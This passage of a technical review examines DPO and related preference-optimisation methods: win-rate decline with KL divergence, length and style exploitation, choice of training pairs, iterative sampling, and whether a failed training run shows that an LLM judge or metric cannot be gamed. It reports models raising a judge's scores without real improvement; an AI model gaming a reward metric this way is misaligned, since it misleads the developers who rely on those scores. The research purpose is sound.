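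GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset. Humans, not GPT-4, had labelled the training pairs.

With all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the constraint was loose, most runs did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse while KL divergence kept increasing. A quarter of the data is about 180 training steps, only about 30 steps after the learning rate reached its full value. Rafailov and colleagues saved only a few checkpoints per run, so the real peak may have been somewhat earlier or later.

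The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, and it moved further from its reference than the larger models did under the same settings. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gemma2-2b, trained with DPO and SLiC on a different dataset of conversations, followed the same general pattern as the Pythia models.

The SLiC results suggest that DPO's infinite target is not the whole explanation for the decline. SLiC's loss stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected outputs once it reaches a finite size, yet SLiC performed much like DPO. IPO also narrows gaps that have grown too large, which may be why it did better, but even IPO didn't prevent the decline in the smaller models.

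### The formula for the curve

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

In this formula $d$ is the distance from the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative, $a - b\log d - b$, to zero puts the peak at

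$$d^* = \exp(a/b - 1).$$

The curve is zero at $d = 0$ and again at $\log d = a/b$. At this second zero, $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there. If the peak is at a KL divergence of 25, for example, the whole gain is gone by about 185.

At $k$ times the peak distance, a model has a share $k(1 - \log k)$ of the maximum gain. This is 85 per cent at half the peak distance and 61 per cent at twice the peak distance. By this formula, stopping too early loses less of the gain than overshooting by the same factor.

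However, the formula has no term for the starting win rate, so if $R$ is the win rate itself, the SFT model has a win rate of zero against the dataset's summaries, which is implausible. $R$ makes more sense as the gain over the starting win rate, and the second zero marks a return to the starting point only under that reading. The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain, because although the formula had roughly half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula.

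### Loss and accuracy don't show the peak

A developer cannot find the peak by watching the training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between a model's loss and its win rate with any of the three methods. Among models of the same size, implicit-reward accuracy predicted win rate no better than loss did. Accuracy and win rate seemed weakly related across the IPO models only because larger models did better on both.

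As the probability of the chosen responses fell, win rate first improved and then declined, so a drop in that probability did not reliably signal a drop in win rate either.

Each win rate comes from comparisons on 256 prompts, so those near 50 per cent have a standard error of about 3 points. This noise could hide a weak relationship, but it should not have hidden a measure that reliably indicated when to stop training.

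### Overfitting or over-optimisation?

The preference labels came from people rather than GPT-4, so the decline has two possible explanations. The models may have overfitted, producing summaries that even the labellers would have liked less. Or they may have over-optimised, learning to exploit something the labellers liked and GPT-4 did not. In that case, a metric that matched the labels could still have been rising.

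Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed the difference between labeller and judge by using one reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the finished summaries. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same summarisation task. At $\beta = 0.01$, the win rate for most methods peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then fell as KL divergence kept growing.

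The judge had supplied every label, so this is overfitting in the sense used here, although Nguyen and colleagues call it over-optimisation. The final model scored lower than the best checkpoint, but not necessarily lower than the starting model.

They trace the problem to how DPO limits movement away from the reference. Near the start of training, the loss on one pair is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

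The last term discourages large gaps. If the current model wrote both responses, the gradient of the squared gap would act, on average, like the gradient of a KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, the model gradually stops writing responses like those in the pairs, so the term loses this effect. In a small example with four responses, its gradient could point against that of the KL penalty when $\beta$ was low. This helps explain why IPO, which uses a squared gap on the same fixed pairs, does not fully solve the problem.

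In another of their experiments, a reward model and GPT-4 ranked the same models in opposite order. DPO with a length penalty won 83.9 per cent of comparisons judged by the reward model, while ordinary DPO won 81.8 per cent. When GPT-4 was the judge, DPO with a length penalty won 58.0 per cent and ordinary DPO won 71.1 per cent. Neither judge had labelled the training pairs, but the disagreement shows why a fall in one judge's scores is weak evidence of a fall in another's.

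### Length and other simple features

Continued training can also exaggerate whatever simple feature separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Fisch and colleagues prove an extreme case of this for a model that ignores word order. If the chosen response is "boil it briefly" and the rejected one is "boil it forever", DPO shifts probability from the chosen response toward "briefly briefly briefly", because that string has the most repetitions of the word found only in the chosen response.

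Length is the most familiar example in real models. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's implicit reward response length alone explained. Length explained far more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more at every size when the KL constraint was tight. They suggest that a model relies on simpler features when it has little capacity or is kept close to its reference model. A length penalty did not remove the later decline in win rate and may have made it worse, so length was not the only cause.

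Whether this lowers the score depends on the metric. The model that Geng and colleagues trained to prefer three section headings to two ended up writing 81, which raised its score under a plain count of headings. A metric that added points for up to four headings and subtracted points for any more would have produced the same preference labels for the same pairs. The model's score would then have collapsed, because the pairs contain no information about when more headings stop improving the score.

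### Small datasets and high learning rates

Small datasets make overfitting easier because the model trains on the same pairs many times. With one pair per prompt, each rejected response has usually lost its only comparison, and Azar and colleagues show that DPO pushes a response's probability toward zero if it never wins.

The learning rate determines how far each step moves the model, so a lower rate may be one reason why Shiroma's translation model lost so much less than ALMA-13B. But a lower rate may only delay the decline if training continues for long enough. The Pythia runs declined even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is lower than Shiroma's.

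### Stopping at the right point

The most direct fix is to save several versions of the model during training, score each version's responses with the metric, and keep the version with the highest score. If the starting model is also a candidate, the developer can reject the whole run when no trained version scores higher.

Choosing a checkpoint this way tends to overstate its score. If five checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest measured win rate would be too high by about 3.6 percentage points on average with 256 prompts, and by about 1.8 with 1,024. The final score therefore needs prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

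Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this setup in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* for Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A 340-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs and scored the trained models. They chose settings and checkpoints on 1,024 prompts and tested the result on another 1,024. In their first experiment, the reward model's scores clearly separated two training datasets, but MT-Bench was too noisy to separate them. An outside benchmark can therefore be a poor basis for deciding when to stop training.

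Early stopping cannot improve the path that training takes, though. Fisch and colleagues argue that when the data mixes pairs of very similar responses with pairs of very different ones, the similar pairs may start to harm the model before it has learned enough from the others.

### Using the size of the score gap

Another repair is to give DPO the information that the labels leave out. The simplest version assumes that each label has some chance of being wrong. If the assumed probability that a label is right is 0.9, the loss is lowest at an implicit-reward gap of 2.2. That target is finite but, like IPO's, it is the same for every pair.

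Reward-model distillation gives each pair its own target. With $m$ as the metric, the loss is

$$\Big(m(x,y_1) - m(x,y_2) - \beta\Delta\Big)^2.$$

Sun and colleagues show that DPO, IPO and distillation belong to one family of losses with different targets. In the table, $\beta = 0.5$ and ten points again equal one unit of reward.

| Method | Target for $\Delta$, 90 v 88 | Target for $\Delta$, 90 v 40 |
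|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | Infinite |
| IPO | 1 | 1 |
| Distillation | 0.4 | 10 |

For the close pair, distillation multiplies the odds of the better response by only about 1.5, so the 88-point response keeps most of its probability relative to the 90-point one. Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss has the same solution as reinforcement learning if the pairs cover every possible response. With real data, the loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the pairs.

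They tested distillation on summaries, using one "oracle" reward model both to relabel the pairs and to score the results. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and trained for about five passes over the data. They chose checkpoints and settings on a validation set.

DPO, IPO and distillation all scored well above the SFT model at every level of length bias. Distillation did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, or more than 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that DPO can raise the labelling metric even over several passes if the developer tunes it and stops training at the right point. The results don't show what the scores would have been without that tuning and choice of stopping point.

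Distillation's advantage over DPO largely disappeared on human-labelled conversations without an artificial length bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which had not labelled the pairs, as the judge, the two methods each won 48.2 per cent of direct comparisons. Distillation from several reward models did slightly better, winning 49.7 per cent to DPO's 46.9 per cent.

In these tests, Fisch and colleagues first had to train a reward model on the preference pairs, which is a source of error. A developer whose metric already scores each response can avoid it by using those scores directly. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, whose last three rounds of training matched the score gaps from the reward model that had labelled most of the pairs.

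### Stronger limits on movement

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty to prevent overfitting. To prevent it, they propose a one-line change to DPO, the chi-squared method mentioned earlier alongside PEPO. In the summarisation experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, this was the only existing method tested that avoided the decline at $\beta = 0.01$.

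Their method gives each pair less weight as the current model becomes less likely to write the two responses in it. The updates therefore shrink as the model moves away from the data, so training slows to a stop without a separate validation set. The method avoided the decline in the same experiment, and on conversations it won 74.0 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 71.1 per cent for ordinary DPO.

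Most of these measurements come from small models. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues used 3 billion. The Pythia results suggest that larger models tolerate more training before their scores decline, but three sizes from one family are too few to predict when a much larger model's score would peak.

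## Which training pairs keep the score from falling?

Stopping training at the right point limits the damage a set of preference pairs can do, but a developer can also choose better pairs by deciding which candidates to compare and which model writes them. The experiments consistently indicate that pairs with nearly equal scores make poor DPO data, and that one source should not supply every chosen response. Results conflict on how bad the rejected response should be and whether a model learns best from its own responses. Most of the experiments also tested the trained models with a judge that had not labelled the pairs, so their results are better evidence about general improvement than about the labelling metric.

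### The best response against the worst

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave worse results beyond a certain number of samples, even though the best of 400 responses will usually score higher than the best of five. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs chosen using the reward model ArmoRM, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with another model's. The length-adjusted win rate was 23.8 per cent before training. It reached 45.2 per cent with pairs from 5 samples and 46.9 with 20, but only 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

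Drawing more samples makes the rejected response worse as well as the chosen one better. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 5 responses averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 400 averages 3.0 below. A response that bad might break off mid-sentence or be in the wrong language. Learning to avoid it does little to correct the model's ordinary mistakes, and lowering the probability of text that the model almost never writes can cause the squeezing effect described earlier.

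Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting to outliers, because more samples lowered the training loss without improving the win rate. They also give a mathematical argument, but in it they replace the implicit rewards in the DPO loss with the reward model's scores. Every implicit reward starts at zero, so a wide gap between the reward model's scores doesn't by itself weaken the update.

They then drew 200 samples per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These make 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained four models on each kind of pair. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rates when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean.

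| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before DPO) | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |
| Lowest of 200 | 14.8 | 42.6 | 15.3 | 30.9 |
| Two below the mean | 19.5 | 48.2 | 18.1 | 32.6 |
| One below the mean | 18.9 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 30.5 |
| At the mean | 18.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| One above the mean | 15.9 | 34.6 | 11.2 | 21.9 |

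Replacing the lowest-scoring rejected response with one that scored two standard deviations below the mean improved all four models. The Llama models did about equally well with any rejected response from that point up to the mean, while the Mistral models gradually did worse as the rejected response got better. The table is stronger evidence for avoiding the lowest-scoring response than for choosing the point two standard deviations below the mean, which Xiao and colleagues call crucial.

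Their practical rule is to use the worst of 5 samples as the rejected response and the best of as many samples as the developer's compute budget allows as the chosen response. With this rule, results generally kept improving up to 200 samples.

Poor pairs mostly made the gains in win rate smaller. Only one of the 84 trained models finished below its starting win rate, by 0.16 points, and its training pairs compared the worst response with one nearly as bad. ArmoRM did not score the trained models, so their average ArmoRM score may have moved differently from the win rate.

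### Absolute quality and the size of the gap

The quality of the chosen response matters even when the gap stays the same. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs, training on pairs whose responses were two standard deviations apart gave a win rate of 38.8 per cent when the chosen response was average, 43.7 when it was one standard deviation above the mean, and 47.8 when it was two above.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated responses from 0 to 9, and the trained models were tested on six separate benchmarks. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. The gaps between chosen and rejected scores had a similar spread in both groups. A likely reason is that what separates an excellent answer from a good one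 differs from what separates a poor answer from a terrible one. A model that already writes decent answers has more to learn from comparing excellent answers with good ones.

The evidence on the size of the rating gap is less consistent. The best results in a study by He and colleagues came from training on pairs whose ratings differed by 2 or 3 points. Models trained on pairs 1 point apart scored 1.29 points lower on the benchmarks, and those trained on pairs at least 4 points apart scored 5.42 points lower. In contrast, Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that the group with the widest gaps gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2 and the group with the narrowest gave the worst.

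These results may be compatible, because "wide" means something different in each study. On a scale that stops at 9, a gap of 4 or more requires a rejected response that scores 5 or less. Wide-gap pairs in *AIR* therefore contained worse rejected responses, and their effect could come partly from that low quality. Pang and colleagues grouped pairs by gap alone, and an ordinary dataset with a few responses per prompt rarely includes anything as extreme as the worst of 200. Discarding pairs that differ by less than one point would also remove about half of UltraFeedback, including chosen responses that can still be useful for SFT.

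Two responses can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose dividing the score gap by a measure of how different the responses are:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(m^+ - m^-) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

Here $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the metric's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose one pair has a score gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 450 and a log-probability difference of 120. Another has a score gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 250 and a log-probability difference of 50. The second pair has the higher DCRM, 0.000025 against 0.000018, because more of the difference between its responses is in quality.

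Across training runs, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Using DCRM to choose new pairs from the same responses improved benchmark results. ArmoRM supplied the scores, and GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models.

A correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. A pair with a high DCRM can still cause likelihood displacement, which edit distance did not predict.

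### Choosing winners with a noisy judge

Narrow gaps are a problem partly because judges make mistakes. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds an independent random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response appears to be

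$$1.42 \times 1.41 \approx 2.0$$

above average. But quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so half of that lead is error. If the judge scored the winner again with a fresh error, it would average only 1.0 above the mean. The winner really is better than average, but by half as much as its first score suggests.

Under the same assumptions, if two responses' scores differ by $g$, the label preferring the higher-scoring one is right with probability $\Phi(g/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

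| Difference between the two scores | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 98% |

The best and worst of eight samples differ by about 4 points on average, so the judge will nearly always label that pair correctly. When two samples are only half a point apart, the judge's label is not much better than chance, yet DPO gives both pairs the same weight at the start of training.

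A learned reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring the winner again would not reveal an error in its score. If an accident of wording raised the score, the policy probably can't reproduce that advantage on new prompts, and the held-out score rises less than expected from the training data. If the reward model consistently gives higher scores for something irrelevant, such as length, the policy can learn to produce it, which leads to over-optimisation.

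Averaging repeated judgements should reduce random error. In the example, averaging four independent scores would raise the winner's true lead from 1.0 to about 1.3. However, He and colleagues found that using a single greedy-decoded score from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave benchmark results 1.9 points higher than using the average of five sampled scores. Greedy decoding already avoids sampling noise, and averaging cannot remove errors that the judge makes every time.

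### Good selectors and good training pairs

A scoring rule that reliably picks the best response can still produce poor preference pairs, because a DPO pair also depends on which response the rule rejects.

Two scoring rules can select the same engine design but produce different DPO pairs. For example, design A might meet every requirement, while B is feasible but far too heavy and C has the right mass but nobody could build it. If both rules rank A first, but one ranks B last and the other ranks C last, the first rule will pair A with B and the second will pair A with C. The first pair contains information about mass and the second about feasibility.

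Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, state this as a proposition. With the candidates, models and $\beta$ fixed, a scoring rule affects the DPO loss only through the set of pairs it produces, and two rules can agree on every winner yet produce different sets. They also limit how far the resulting gradients can differ. For two sets of equal size, the difference is at most

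$$2G\,(1 - \text{overlap}),$$

where the overlap is the share of pairs the sets have in common and $G$ is an upper limit on the gradient from any one pair. With 90 per cent overlap, the gradients can differ by at most $0.2G$. With little overlap, the bound is too loose to predict anything.

They tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that proposed engine designs. A learned critic scored each candidate for feasibility and mass, and four rules combined those scores differently. Each rule produced 4,000 training pairs from the same candidates, and the DPO runs were otherwise identical. A simplified engineering model, separate from the critic, then checked whether the trained models' designs met the requirements. For the best-of-16 column, the same selector chose one of 16 designs from each trained model.

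| Rule for ranking candidates | Pairs shared with the first rule | Success per design | Success with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require feasibility, then rank by mass | 100% | 31.1% | 75.8% |
| Feasibility weight of 0.1 | 15% | 31.2% | 77.0% |
| Feasibility weight of 0.005 | 21% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| Equal weights | 10% | 13.4% | 59.6% |

The weight of 0.005 had worked best for selecting designs on validation data. As a selector, it captured 88 per cent of the available improvement, compared with 92 per cent for the first rule. But its training pairs differed greatly in mass and hardly at all in feasibility, and the model trained on them did much worse. The model trained with a weight of 0.1 did as well as the one trained with the first rule, despite sharing only 15 per cent of its pairs, so low overlap need not be harmful. All four trained models improved on the original, which succeeded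 2.6 per cent of the time.

The difference disappeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the two scores measured correctness and format. Once nearly every response used the right format, the format score barely varied, and the two rules built pairs with almost the same information. The models trained on these pairs solved 64.7 and 64.2 per cent of problems per attempt.

In a third task, Cieślak and Łubiński trained three models to write programs for processing heart recordings. This time, the weights that were best for selection matched the feasibility-first rule's results and shared about 80 per cent or more of its pairs. A rule that the researchers had designed specifically to build better pairs did much worse than the feasibility-first rule in two models and better in the third, where every version performed badly. The researchers suggest that developers train on pairs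 from the feasibility-first rule when it is available.

### When one source supplies every winner

In the translation experiments, scores fell only when a single source supplied every chosen response. Huang and Goyal tested this more cleanly in chat models. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the generally weaker Mistral-7B. In one dataset, the chosen response was the one ArmoRM scored higher, and in another it was always Gemma's. They also built datasets from a single model, pairing the best and worst of five samples as scored by ArmoRM. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

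| Responses | Who picked the winner | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before DPO) | – | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| The model's own | ArmoRM | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma only | ArmoRM | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral only | ArmoRM | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from each | ArmoRM | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| One from each | Gemma always wins | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The last two rows use the same responses but different labels. ArmoRM preferred Mistral's response in roughly 30 per cent of pairs, and training on its labels raised the smaller model's score well above its starting point. Reversing the labels on those pairs, so that Gemma always won, left the score well below the starting point. When one source always wins, a model can lower the loss by learning to recognise that source's style. Gemma used more emojis, for example, and the trained models picked up stylistic habits like this.

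However, the smaller model's win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose from 10.9 to 14.9 per cent with the same Gemma-always-wins data. The single-model datasets also had an advantage unrelated to their source, because ArmoRM chose from five responses instead of two.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, the chosen responses were high-scoring ones from other models, and the rejected responses were low-scoring ones from the model being trained. Training on these pairs lowered the model's average over three benchmarks from 16.9 to 15.9. Most of the fall came from LiveBench, while the Arena-Hard score rose slightly. Poor chosen responses don't explain the fall, since Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored them highly. The average rose to 23.4 when the sources were reversed, and to 29.4 with mixed pairs, in which either source could supply the chosen response.

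It is less clear whether both responses should come from the model itself. In *AIR*, the mixed pairs scored 1.38 points higher than pairs written entirely by other models and 2.56 points higher than pairs written entirely by the model itself. In the table above, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat did best with its own responses, but LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct did slightly better with Gemma's than with its own.

### Fixed data and repeated sampling

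Training on a model's own responses can mean sampling one batch before training, sampling a new batch after each round, or sampling continuously. Only the last two use the metric to score responses that training has made more likely. This helps when the original pairs don't cover some bad responses, because a bad response that becomes more likely in one round can be used as a rejected response in the next.

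Studies in 2024 that compared fixed and repeated sampling generally found repeated sampling better. Tang and colleagues found that it had an advantage even when both methods started with the same preference data. Tajwar and colleagues studied when sampling from the current model helps, in a setting where the reward model could learn from additional outside preferences. Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) that both studies overlooked the quality of the reward model.

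In their own experiment, a "golden" reward model relabelled a public dataset of conversations and later scored the trained models. Ordinary DPO trained Pythia-2.8B directly on the relabelled pairs. The iterative version first trained a second reward model on the same pairs. Then, in each of three rounds, Pythia generated new responses to a third of the prompts, the second reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO updated Pythia. The table gives the change in the golden reward model's average score and the share of comparisons won against the starting model.

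| Method | Change in score | Win rate over the starting model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | +1.22 | 78.6% | 0.92 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | +0.16 | 53.0% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | +1.20 | 78.0% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | +1.71 | 84.3% | 2.67 hours |

One round of training on the model's own responses did much worse than training on the fixed pairs, though it used fewer prompts. Repeated sampling did better than the fixed pairs only in the third round. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* had earlier found that even one batch of the model's own pairs beat fixed pairs, so whether a single batch helps seems to depend on the setup.

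Zhang and colleagues attribute part of iterative DPO's advantage to the separate reward model, which was more accurate on new responses than DPO's implicit reward. To test this, they combined the reward model's predicted probabilities with the original labels and trained on the original pairs, without sampling new responses. This raised the golden score by 1.39 in 1.55 hours, closing about a third of the score gap between fixed-pair and iterative DPO and about 70 per cent of the win-rate gap. The new responses used in iterative DPO probably account for much of the rest.

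Kim and colleagues used one Skywork reward model throughout their iterative experiment. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT and the UltraFeedback pairs, then replaced the chosen responses with the model's own highest-scoring samples. After a round of DPO, they repeated the process with samples from the newly trained model. Scores rose with each stage, both on prompts similar to the training data and on unfamiliar ones. The second-round model won 52.1 per cent of comparisons with the first-round model and 58.6 per cent with a model trained on the original pairs. It had received an extra round of training, so better data may not explain the whole improvement.

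Reinforcement learning keeps sampling responses from the model as it trains. In one common version, GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. This constant correction may help explain why reinforcement learning raised the judge's score in *How2Everything*, while SFT on the reference procedures often lowered it. But continuous sampling doesn't always keep the score from falling. Zhang and Ranganath found many reinforcement-learning runs that ended with a lower score than the starting model on the judge they were optimising.

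### The drawbacks of resampling

Repeated sampling takes more computation, because the model has to generate new responses and the metric has to score them. It nearly tripled the training time in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. An option that requires less computation is to keep the fixed pairs but give less weight to responses the current model is unlikely to generate. Song (2026) describes this in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* as a way to correct for outdated or outside data.

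Iterative training is also more vulnerable to a bad judge. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment after randomly reversing some of the preference labels.

| Labels reversed | Change in score, fixed pairs | Change in score, iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.22 | +1.71 |
| 30% | +0.66 | +0.82 |
| 45% | +0.14 | −1.50 |

With 45 per cent of labels reversed, iterative DPO left the model far below its starting score, and the trained model won 16.8 per cent of comparisons with the original. Most of the fall happened in the first round. The second reward model was trained on the noisy labels and then selected all the new pairs. Random errors would not have pushed training in a consistent direction, so a fall this large suggests that the reward model had learned to give higher scores to some kinds of worse response.

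Another drawback is a loss of diversity. Kim and colleagues analyse a simplified model whose responses are numbers from a normal distribution, and whose score falls with the squared distance from a target. If every round reaches the ideal DPO solution, both the distance between the average response and the target and the variance of the responses shrink. After $t$ rounds, each is at this fraction of its original value:

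$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the starting variance. With $\beta = 2$ and a starting variance of 1, three rounds reduce both to a quarter. If the average response started 3 units from the target, the average score would rise from −10 to −0.8. The score improves every round, but the responses also become more alike. That is harmless when there is one right answer, but not when users want several different stories or ideas. Song describes methods that counter this by deliberately keeping rare responses that still score well.

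As the model improves, its new samples can also become less useful for keeping the metric itself accurate. In the heart-recording task, Cieślak and Łubiński used a separate classifier to check whether a program fitted the device's time and memory limits. After DPO, the models rarely broke those limits, so new samples contained few failures for the classifier to learn from. The researchers retrained the classifier on these samples, with correct labels, in four settings. In one setting, the chance that it ranked an acceptable program above an unacceptable one fell from 100 to 76.5 per cent on programs from the original model. Adding an equal number of programs from before DPO prevented the decline.

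## What does a rise or fall in the metric say about the model?

A metric only approximates quality, so a model's held-out score and its quality can move in opposite directions. Training's failure to raise a metric is also usually a weak reason to trust that metric, because many training runs would fail to raise any metric.

### When training fails to raise the score

A model may be able to game an LLM judge, meaning raise its score without improving, even if fine-tuning on the judge's highest-scoring responses doesn't raise the score. That result would be good evidence that the judge can't be gamed if the training were an effective way to raise scores. But the training may have failed because the examples came from a weaker model or, in direct preference optimisation, because probability moved to bad responses outside the preference pairs. Those problems can occur whether the metric is sound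 or gameable.

Seeing no rise should change the developer's mind only a little. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this kind of training fails to raise gameable metrics 40 per cent of the time and sound metrics, which only a real improvement can raise, 80 per cent of the time. That result then halves the odds that the metric is gameable (0.40/0.80). A stronger method of raising scores would fail less often with both kinds of metric, so its failure would be more informative.

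| Test | No rise if gameable | No rise if sound | A 50% belief that the metric is gameable becomes | An 80% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak training | 40% | 80% | 33% | 67% |
| Strong optimisation | 5% | 40% | 11% | 33% |

Repeating the weak test doesn't necessarily help. If three runs share a learning rate that is too low, they will all fail for the same reason, so the developer can't halve the odds three times.

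An experiment in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the training method. The paper studies metrics of faithfulness, or whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it reached its answer. One metric, Adding Mistake, inserts an error into the reasoning and measures how far the probability of the original answer drops. A bigger drop gives a higher score because it suggests that the answer depends on the reasoning.

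For each question, the model generated several pieces of reasoning, which were scored with the metric. SFT trained the model on the highest-scoring one, and DPO trained it to prefer that one to the lowest-scoring one. The trained models were then scored with the same metric on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Questions | Score before | Change after SFT | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
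| Qwen2.5-7B | OpenBookQA | 0.132 | −0.033 | +0.029 |
| Gemma3-4B | OpenBookQA | 0.037 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Llama3.1-8B | OpenBookQA | 0.097 | +0.088 | +0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LogiQA | 0.430 | +0.015 | +0.184 |
| Gemma3-4B | LogiQA | 0.490 | −0.099 | +0.142 |
| Llama3.1-8B | LogiQA | 0.446 | −0.056 | +0.176 |

SFT lowered the score in half of these six cases, while DPO raised it in all of them. A researcher who had tried only SFT might have concluded that the metric was hard to game. Across all five metrics that Sun and colleagues used for training, the score on the training metric rose in 29 of 30 DPO runs and 26 of 30 SFT runs.

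Even a successful run may stop far short of the highest score a model could reach. On OpenBookQA, DPO raised Llama's score on another metric, Early Answering, from 0.121 to 0.148. Combining the weight changes from that run with those from a run that had targeted a third metric raised the score to 0.376 without any more training.

None of this shows whether the models' reasoning became more faithful, because nobody has a definitive measure of faithfulness to compare with. There is some reason to doubt that it did, since training for Adding Mistake lowered the score on another faithfulness metric, Paraphrasing, in 8 of 12 cases.

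### What a stronger test needs

Best-of-n avoids the problem of failed training because it involves no training. A developer can take the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each prompt from the starting model, then use some other measure to check whether quality rises along with the metric. If scores follow a normal distribution, the winner will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the metric is bound to rise. If quality doesn't, selecting on the metric raises the score without improving the responses, and a failed training run is not evidence against this.

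However, best-of-n can select only from responses that the model already writes. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is about

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 10 for 60,000. A metric that works well on these responses could still give high scores to strange text that the model almost never writes. On-policy reinforcement learning is a better test of that, because it can move the model toward such text. It raised the judge's score in *How2Everything*, where SFT had often lowered it.

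A developer who relies on a training run also needs evidence that the model learned from its data, and the DPO margin is not enough. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. It warns that DPO can fit its pairs perfectly without changing what the model writes, especially when the dataset is small and the model's original tendency is strong. A better check is to have the trained model write new responses to the training prompts and score those. If even these score no higher than before, the training failed to optimise the metric, and the run provides very little evidence about whether a better optimiser could game it.

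The most direct test is to optimise the outputs themselves. *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (2026) does this for systems that extract one person's voice from a recording. Several entries on a public leaderboard had scored above 3.5 on DNSMOS, a learned metric of speech quality, and the MERL team suspected that developers could over-optimise such metrics. They altered individual recordings to raise different combinations of metrics, to show how far training toward those metrics could raise them. A successful attack shows that the metric has a weakness, though ordinary training may never exploit it. If a determined attack fails, the failure is much better evidence for the metric than a failed round of SFT.

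### When the score falls

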